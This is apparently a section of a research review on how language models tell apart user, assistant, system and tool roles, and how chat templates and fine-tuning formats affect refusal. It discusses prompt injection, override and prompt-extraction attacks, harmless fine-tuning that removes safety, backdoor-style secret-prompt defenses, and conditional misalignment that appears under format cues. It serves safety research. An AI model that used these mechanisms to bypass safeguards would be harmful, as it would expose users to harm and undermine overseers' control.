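The Assistant Axis concerns the character in the assistant's turn. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured something more basic, which is whether the network represents a passage as the user's words, the assistant's, or those of another source. (Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in text that a model should treat only as data.)

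In ordinary conversations, tags and style go together. Text in user tags reads like a person's question, and text in reasoning tags reads like working notes. A probe trained on such conversations could learn either one. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each passage separately in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, so that the tags changed but the passage didn't. They added random filler where needed so that a passage's position didn't reveal its tag.

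At each layer they trained one linear probe to predict the tag from the state at a single token:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the state, r is one of the roles, s runs over all the roles, and w_r and b_r are numbers that the probe learns for role r. The probes read only the states at the words of the passage, not those at the tags. The scores below come from the middle layer.

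Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a two-turn conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one pair of user tags. The table shows the average score each kind of text received for its original role.

| Text originally written as | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
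| The assistant's answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's question | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Reasoning inside user tags scored 2% as user text. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, but they still identified the reasoning when its tags were missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues infer that the network represents "tagged as reasoning" and "written like reasoning" in much the same way.

One conversation about tomatoes is a small sample, so they repeated the test on 200 conversations with four models. Real people had written the user messages, and each model wrote its own replies. This time, the wrong tags were the ones that mark tool output.

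| Model | User text in user tags, scored as user | User text in tool tags, scored as user | Assistant text in assistant tags, scored as assistant | Assistant text in tool tags, scored as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

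Assistant text in tool tags still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text and never above 12.4% as tool output. This pattern held from the early layers onward, and the tags did not regain influence later in the network. If the tags alone determined the scores, the second and fourth columns of figures would be close to zero.

A high assistant score doesn't mean that a model is behaving as usual. A model that claims to be human while comforting a user might still be writing text that the probes attribute to the assistant. Applying both the probes and the axis to a drifting conversation would show whether the model's character can change while the probes still identify the speaker as the assistant.

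#### Position as a cue for the system role

System messages have no single style, but they nearly always come first. To test whether position acts as a cue, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the start scored close to 100% as system text on their probes. The score then fell steadily, and the real system message scored about 5%. The probes couldn't have learned this link between position and role from their training data, where position was unrelated to the tags, so it must come from the model.

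They also tried to predict what gpt-oss-20b would do when a system message and a user message gave conflicting instructions. On 160 such prompts, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model followed with an accuracy measure of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Predicting from the number of tokens gave 0.59. The scores are therefore related to behavior but leave much of it unexplained. Ye and colleagues measured the position effect in only one model, and it may differ in others because developers train the system role in very different ways.

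### Shortcuts in place of roles

An earlier study, *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), shows how a model can come to rely on the wrong cues. Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to treat the system message as an instruction and everything in the user message as data. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

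The training data contained about 2,300 such examples and no attacks. The researchers then tested whether the models kept to the system's instruction when the user's message tried to override or extract it. Leaving attacks out of training made it harder for the models to succeed by memorizing what an attack looks like.

After training, the models did much better, partly because they had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, as instructions wherever they appeared. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs barely changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. On one of the four tests, Llama's share of correct responses rose from 33% to 96%.

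The model also relied on a second shortcut, distance from the start of the text. Adding a few general sentences before the main instruction, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, cut its accuracy on one task from 100% to below 50%. Placing them after the instruction lowered accuracy much less. Wang and colleagues found a similar decline when they inserted empty tokens, or when they changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model was treating the earliest text as the instruction and giving everything later about equal weight.

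They suggest that pretrained networks are very good at marking the first few tokens of a text but have seen far fewer chat-style markers, so a small amount of fine-tuning would strengthen the existing position cue. The researchers produced these shortcuts through their own fine-tuning on short prompts, so the results don't prove that commercial models have them. But the position effect in gpt-oss-20b suggests that full-scale chat training can leave a similar shortcut.

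#### A gap between the roles

Wang and colleagues first tried training the marker tokens themselves to be more distinctive, which helped very little. Their method instead changes the position numbers. If the last system token has number k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, where d is a fixed gap of 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same. They fine-tune the model with the gap in place.

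The table shows the share of test cases in which each model responded correctly after training on the original examples, without any swaps. In two of the tests, the user tries to summarize or sidestep the system's instruction. In the third, the user tries to extract it, and in the fourth, the user tries to take over the task.

| Model and training | Summarize | Sidestep | Extract | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
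| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama, trained markers | 93% | 89% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama, position gap | 85% | 94% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma, standard fine-tuning | 99% | 100% | 70% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained markers | 99% | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| Gemma, position gap | 99% | 100% | 92% | 50% |

The gap helped most on extraction, hardly helped on Llama's takeover test, and slightly lowered Llama's performance on the first test. Llama's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 96% to 97% with the gap and 98% without it. The method makes up for the markers' weakness by giving the network another cue, which the developer controls because nothing a user types can remove the gap.

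### Whether tags mark a boundary at all

Ye and colleagues write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the network's internal states, which is a stronger claim than that role tags are weak. Their own measurements don't quite support it. They accepted only probes that could identify the tags on web passages held back from training, so the states at ordinary words must contain information about the tags around them.

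Tags also shifted the scores on real conversations. For gpt-oss-20b, putting user text in tool tags lowered the text's user score from 99.7% to 87.6%. The odds in favor of "user" fell substantially, from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1, though this conversion is rough because the percentages are averages over many tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, the odds hardly moved.

The probe's scores for the different roles must add up to 1, so if style affects the state more than the tags do, the role that matches the style will get most of the score, even if the tag can still be read from the state. A second set of probes, trained on conversations with randomly shuffled tags, could show how much information about the tags remains.

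Behavior provides better evidence for a boundary. Before their main experiments, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, along with a sentence telling it to ignore those limits. They put the sentence either at the end of the system message or at the start of the user message, positions separated by little but the turn markers. GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. The tags evidently changed how much authority the sentence had. After fine-tuning meant to teach the model to rank roles, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2% respectively, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the boundary.

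The probes also leave out the tokens where earlier experiments found the largest effects. Re-inserting an assistant header partway through a harmful answer restored most refusals, and omitting the tokens that close the user's turn made refusals less common. Tags seem to be weak labels for text the network has already read but strong cues for what it writes next. The claim that there is no boundary may therefore be nearly right for text already read, but it is wrong for the text that follows.

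### What is left when the tags are removed

If the network infers the speaker from tags, style and position together, an experiment that strips out the tags leaves the other two cues in place. G, as defined earlier, then measures only the effect of the tags. Any assistant behavior that style and position bring out counts toward W, the part that seems to come from the weights alone. A trait that persists without the template may therefore still depend on these other cues.

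A single harmful request in plain format contains none of the assistant's writing, so little in it suggests that an assistant will answer. This could explain why several models refused much less often without the template. Removing the tags from a long conversation should have a smaller effect, because the text still contains many replies in the assistant's style. Researchers could test this by removing the tags from conversations of increasing length and measuring how often models refuse the final request.

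The style of the text can also weaken assistant behavior while the role tags stay in place, for example when a reply already contains part of a harmful answer. A fair test of style and tags would put both assistant-style text and other text inside and outside the template, and would include a base model in every condition.

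## Training experiments that change the template

In these experiments, researchers fine-tune an aligned model on harmless examples in one format, then measure how often it answers harmful requests in that format and in another. If refusal depends on the chat template, the format of the fine-tuning data should affect how often the model still refuses.

Further training tends to make a chat-tuned model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Xiangyu Qi and others reported this in 2023 for ordinary instruction data. The finding matters to companies that adapt such a model to mathematics or medicine and assume it will stay as safe.

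Write A for the attack success rate, f for the training format and g for the test format. The loss of safety is

Δ(f, g) = A(trained in f, tested in g) − A(original model, tested in g)

If format made no difference, Δ would be the same for every f and g.

### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Later work builds on an experiment by Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, separately with each of five templates, and tested each model with all five. Two templates had no instruction tags. One was a bare question and answer, and the other used the wording of Alpaca, an instruction dataset. Two more put the same wordings inside Llama's instruction tags. The fifth combined the tags with the safety prompt that Llama 2's developers recommended, a system message asking for helpful, honest and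 harmless answers.

The safety test used DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests written for the study, in four categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rates for the three test templates that have tags, averaged over three training runs.

| Training template | Test: bare question in tags | Test: Alpaca wording in tags | Test: safety prompt in tags |
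|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Bare question, no tags | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Alpaca wording, no tags | 4.9% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Bare question in tags | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording in tags | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt in tags | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In each column, the least safe model is the one trained on the template used in the test. Oddly, using the safety prompt in both training and testing produced a less safe model than never using it (18.1% against 11.0%).

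Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at test time, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". When they trained on bare questions and tested with the safety prompt, the attack success rate was 1.1% and the model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems. When they used the safety prompt in both, the attack success rate was 18.1% and the model solved 33.5% of the problems. Stopping training early gave a worse balance between safety and mathematics performance.

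This strategy concerns a system message rather than role tokens, but two pairs of training templates differ almost only in their tags, so the grid also shows the effect of the tags. For the Alpaca wording, training without tags did some damage, raising the success rate on the tagged version by about 6 points, while training with tags raised it by about 42. For the bare question, the increases were 5 points without tags and 8 points with them.

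The results for other models are less consistent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on bare questions, adding the safety prompt at test time cut the rate from 22.8% to 4.5%. But among the fine-tuned versions tested on bare questions, the one trained on bare questions was the safest, which is the reverse of the Llama pattern. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B Instruct answered half of the requests without a safety prompt and 4.5% with one. After fine-tuning, its rate was 19% under the recommended strategy and 48% under the usual practice of keeping the safety prompt throughout training and testing, so the strategy preserved only part of the model's original safety.

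When the test included the safety prompt, an automated attack succeeded against the original Llama model 2% of the time and against the Llama model trained on bare questions 15% of the time.

Adding safety examples to the mathematics data helped against familiar kinds of request. With about 2,500 harmful requests and safe replies added, no tagged combination had an attack success rate above 3.5% on DirectHarm4. Lyu's team then wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. When the safety prompt was used in both training and testing, the model answered 38% of these if trained without the safety examples and 12% if trained with them. When the model was trained on bare questions and the safety prompt was added only in testing, it answered 5% without the safety examples and 4% with them.

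The researchers say their understanding of the strategy "remains quite limited". It may work because fine-tuning without the safety prompt leaves the model's learned response to that prompt mostly intact.

### Distilling a small model in two formats

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and two colleagues ran a similar comparison with distillation, in which a small student model learns partly from a larger teacher's probabilities. The students were chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each had a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters from its own family, and each could already refuse. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers, with the loss

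L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD, where α = 0.5

L_CE, which makes up half of the training signal, is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss on Dolly's own answers. L_KD measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's.

Each student was trained either in its family's chat template or in a format without special tokens ("plain training" below). The plain format still included Alpaca's opening sentence and its headings for the instruction and the response. In the main comparison, all tests used the chat template, as a deployed product would. The usefulness score measures how much the student's answers overlap with reference answers on four sets of ordinary instructions.

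| Student | Measure | Original | After plain training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | Attack success, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | Usefulness | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | Attack success, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | Usefulness | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
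| Qwen2.5 3B | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | Attack success, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | Usefulness | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

Chat training reduced safety more in all six comparisons. The largest gaps were for Gemma on SORRY-Bench (+35.3 points with chat training, +3.1 with the other format), Qwen on HarmBench (+13.1 and +0.1) and Llama on HarmBench (+27.6 and +17.6). On two other sets of harmful requests, no student's rate rose by more than 8.3 points in either format. Small differences deserve little weight, particularly because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent.

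Llama's 17.6-point loss after plain training is probably an outlier. The same student, trained in the same format with two other distillation objectives, had success rates of 12.6% and 12.5% on HarmBench. Supervised fine-tuning without a teacher gave 12.2%, and all three rates are close to the original model's. After chat training, the same three methods gave rates between 22.5% and 26.6%, so the gap between the formats is likely real.

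Without a teacher, chat-format fine-tuning also damaged larger models. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma 2 9B's rate rose by 34.3 points after chat training and 0.5 after plain training. The one exception is on HarmBench, where fine-tuning the small Gemma in plain format did more harm than fine-tuning it in the chat template. The results for this plain-trained model are hard to trust, though, because its SORRY-Bench rate is 28.7% in two of the paper's tables and 17.8% in another.

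#### The cost in usefulness

Plain training was safer, but the students also showed less learning when tested with the chat template. Llama gained about half as much usefulness as it did from chat training, Qwen less than a quarter as much, and Gemma about a sixth as much. A student that barely changes will keep most of its refusals whether or not they depend on the template.

Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the Llama student distilled in plain format was less useful than one fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher (24.8 against 29.1), yet had a higher attack success rate on HarmBench (29.8% against 22.5%). This argument depends on the suspicious 29.8% figure. If any of the other three plain-format results replaced it, the less useful student would also be safer.

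They also mixed the two formats in the training data and concluded that safety is more sensitive than usefulness to the share of chat examples. Their results for Gemma and Llama can support a more optimistic conclusion, that mixing is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves some of the extra harm, particularly in Gemma. With half of the examples in the chat template, both students got about 90% of the extra usefulness that full chat training adds over plain training. Gemma also got about 61% of the extra harm on SORRY-Bench, and Llama about 23%. Llama's HarmBench rate was lower with the half-and-half mixture than with plain training (23.1% against 29.8%), although the plain figure is again doubtful.

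### Whether the student's template drives the loss

Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and the student different formats to find out which one the damage comes from. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in points, for the two families they tested this way.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
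| Plain | Plain | +0.6 | +17.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
| Plain | Chat | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Chat | Plain | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Chat | Chat | +4.1 | +27.6 | +35.3 | +8.0 |

They conclude that the student's template matters most, because a chat-format student with a plain-format teacher lost slightly more safety than the reverse pairing. The differences are only 0.3 to 2 points, and with a plain-format teacher, switching the student from plain to chat lowered the success rate in three of the four columns. The large losses occur when both models use the chat template, as Budathoki's team also observes. The data show an interaction between the two formats, but not that the student's format is enough by itself.

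The table is also hard to reconcile with the experiments without a teacher. Chat-format fine-tuning alone raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate by 37 points, and the same kind of fine-tuning makes up half of the distillation loss. Yet with a plain-format teacher added, the rate rose by only 2 points. The teacher's probabilities may have counteracted the fine-tuning and kept the student close to its original behavior. If so, the mismatched students should also have gained little usefulness, but the paper gives no usefulness scores for them.

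### Changes in the refusal direction

For each student, Budathoki's team also computed the refusal direction before and after training. Plain training barely changed it, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 between the old and new directions. After chat training, the similarities were 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Chat training also brought harmful and harmless requests closer together along the refusal direction. In Gemma the gap between them fell from 369 to 176, while in Llama it fell only from 20.4 to 18.5.

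These shifts match the safety losses, but the measurement is confounded because the harmless requests came from Dolly, the dataset the students had trained on. Chat training would change how a student represents Dolly's instructions in the chat template, and this alone could rotate the direction even if the student's representation of harmful requests stayed the same. Repeating the measurement with harmless requests from another source would show whether this explains the shifts.

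A small test on 40 harmful requests suggests that chat training did not erase refusal. Removing the refusal direction from the chat-trained students raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen, so the direction was still preventing many harmful answers. In Llama the rate fell, but 9 of the 40 outputs became repetitive or off topic, and the judge counted these as safe.

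### Newly trained compliance or lost safety

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusal is closely linked to the template's role tokens, and that repeated training on harmless answers after those tokens weakens the link. Under this account, training without the template preserves safety because the training data doesn't include the tokens that trigger refusal.

Another explanation predicts the same main result. Fine-tuning on Dolly teaches a model to answer every instruction directly, and the model may associate this new compliance with the format used in training. Its original tendency to refuse could then survive in all formats but be overridden wherever the new compliance is strong. Plain training would look safe because the test used a format that did not appear in fine-tuning.

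Testing in plain format can help separate the two accounts. If the original safety depends on the chat template, training in plain format should reduce safety little in either test format. If the new compliance depends on its training format, a student trained in plain format should become much less safe in that format but stay safe in the chat template. The table shows the change in attack success on SORRY-Bench, in points, compared with the original student in the same test format.

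| Student | Plain training, plain test | Plain training, chat test | Chat training, chat test | Chat training, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +15.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | +19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +21.1 | +3.1 | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +12.7 | −1.4 | +4.7 | +9.2 |

The plain-trained students support the second account. In all three, the damage was far larger in the format they were trained in. The original students also complied with only 20% to 45% of the requests in plain format, so training could still reduce their refusals in that format.

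The chat-trained students fit it less well, because their damage spread to plain format and was even larger there. On HarmBench, however, chat training did much more damage in the chat template than in plain format for Llama (27.6 points against 7.1) and Qwen (13.1 against 4.6), and slightly less for Gemma.

Removing parts of the chat template at test time also gives mixed results. Chat-trained Llama's added harm on HarmBench fell from 27.6 points with the full template to 9.4 without the markers for the start and end of text and turns, and to 2.4 without the role markers. For Qwen the figures were 13.1, 6.0 and −3.0. These drops would be expected if the new compliance depended on the full format, but they arise partly because the original models, the baseline for added harm, also became less safe. The original Qwen student's harm rate rose from 17.7% to 48.8% without role markers. Gemma's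 added harm stayed near 8 points in all three conditions. Budathoki's team reasonably concludes that no single part of the template explains the damage.

The grid from Lyu and colleagues contains better evidence for the second account. After training on Alpaca's wording inside the instruction tags, Llama 2-Chat answered 46.4% of harmful requests in that template. It answered 8.1% when the same tags contained the request without Alpaca's wording. Training had therefore left the connection between the tags and refusal mostly intact, and the model refused less when Alpaca's wording was present.

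Other training experiments have found that new behavior becomes tied to fixed features of the training data. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this "conditionalization". Using one arbitrary prompt throughout training can stop a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning on answers to requests in a particular style raises the risk from harmful requests in that style. As a defense, it proposes adding safety examples in the same style.

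Both accounts may be incomplete. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations for the harm done by harmless fine-tuning, including that safety depends on a small set of weights and that models easily revert to tendencies from pretraining. These could weaken refusal in every format, which might explain why the damage from chat training spread. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune a model in its own chat template, then measure its refusals and usefulness in several unfamiliar ones. Refusals that returned in the new templates would suggest that compliance depends on the training format, rather than that the model had lost its safety, which would be the likelier explanation if refusals were missing everywhere.

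### Tying safety to a cue on purpose

A developer can also attach a behavior to a format deliberately. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea of backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger. They considered a company that lets customers upload data and fine-tune its model. Before training, the company adds a few examples of refused harmful requests to the customer's data. Each example begins with a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. After training, the company puts the same secret prompt before every request.

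To test the defense, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 3.3% to 94.9%. Adding 11 ordinary safety examples lowered the rate to 34.9%. When those 11 examples included the secret prompt, which was also used in testing, the rate fell to 3.6%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding rates were 75.6% with no defense, 60.0% with ordinary safety examples and 14.9% with the secret prompt. These rates were measured by checking responses for refusal phrases, but a GPT-4 judge ranked the methods in the same order.

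Two controls show that the gain depends on the cue. For a model trained on ordinary safety examples, adding the secret prompt barely changed the attack success rate (33.1% with the prompt, 34.9% without). Omitting the prompt for the model trained with it raised the rate from 3.6% to 26.2%. Most of the added safety is therefore template-conditional, although 26.2% is still lower than the 34.9% for ordinary examples.

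The chat template is a much weaker cue than the secret prompt. It comes before harmful and harmless answers alike, so training doesn't teach the network to link it with refusal in particular. The secret prompt came only before refusals and never appeared in the harmful examples. This contrast is presumably why 11 examples were enough.

A cue that always precedes refusals could also make a model refuse too often, as the polite opening phrase in *Refuse without Refusal* did. Wang and colleagues found no extra loss of general ability on three benchmarks of ordinary questions and tasks, but these don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive refusal is most likely.

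The defense also works only while the provider controls the model and keeps the prompt secret. Anyone who has the weights can leave the prompt out, so the method does little for openly released models. Wang's team chose random tokens partly because a user might guess a meaningful prompt and train against it. Random tokens also worked slightly better than meaningful safety prompts, which gave attack success rates of 7.3% and 7.6%.

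A test with the cue can also hide what the model does without it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that bad behavior could likewise be rare without a cue and much more frequent with one. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers under 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In a separate experiment, models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in coding-like contexts after further training on 10,000 harmless examples.

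Developers sometimes create this kind of dependence on purpose, to keep an unwanted trait out of normal use. In inoculation prompting, the training data include a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and the model later runs without that prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code in this way rarely showed wider misalignment by default, but that similar prompts could bring it out. Even a system prompt saying that the model writes secure code brought it out to some degree. Models can evidently respond to text that resembles the training prompt, so the developer doesn't fully control where the behavior appears.

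Context distillation moves a behavior from the prompt into the weights. According to Lyu and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat's developers generated safe replies with a safety prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those replies without the prompt. The fine-tuned model answered 2.8% of the DirectHarm4 requests without the safety prompt and none with it. This small difference is consistent with the method's aim, but the tests did not include the model before this fine-tuning.
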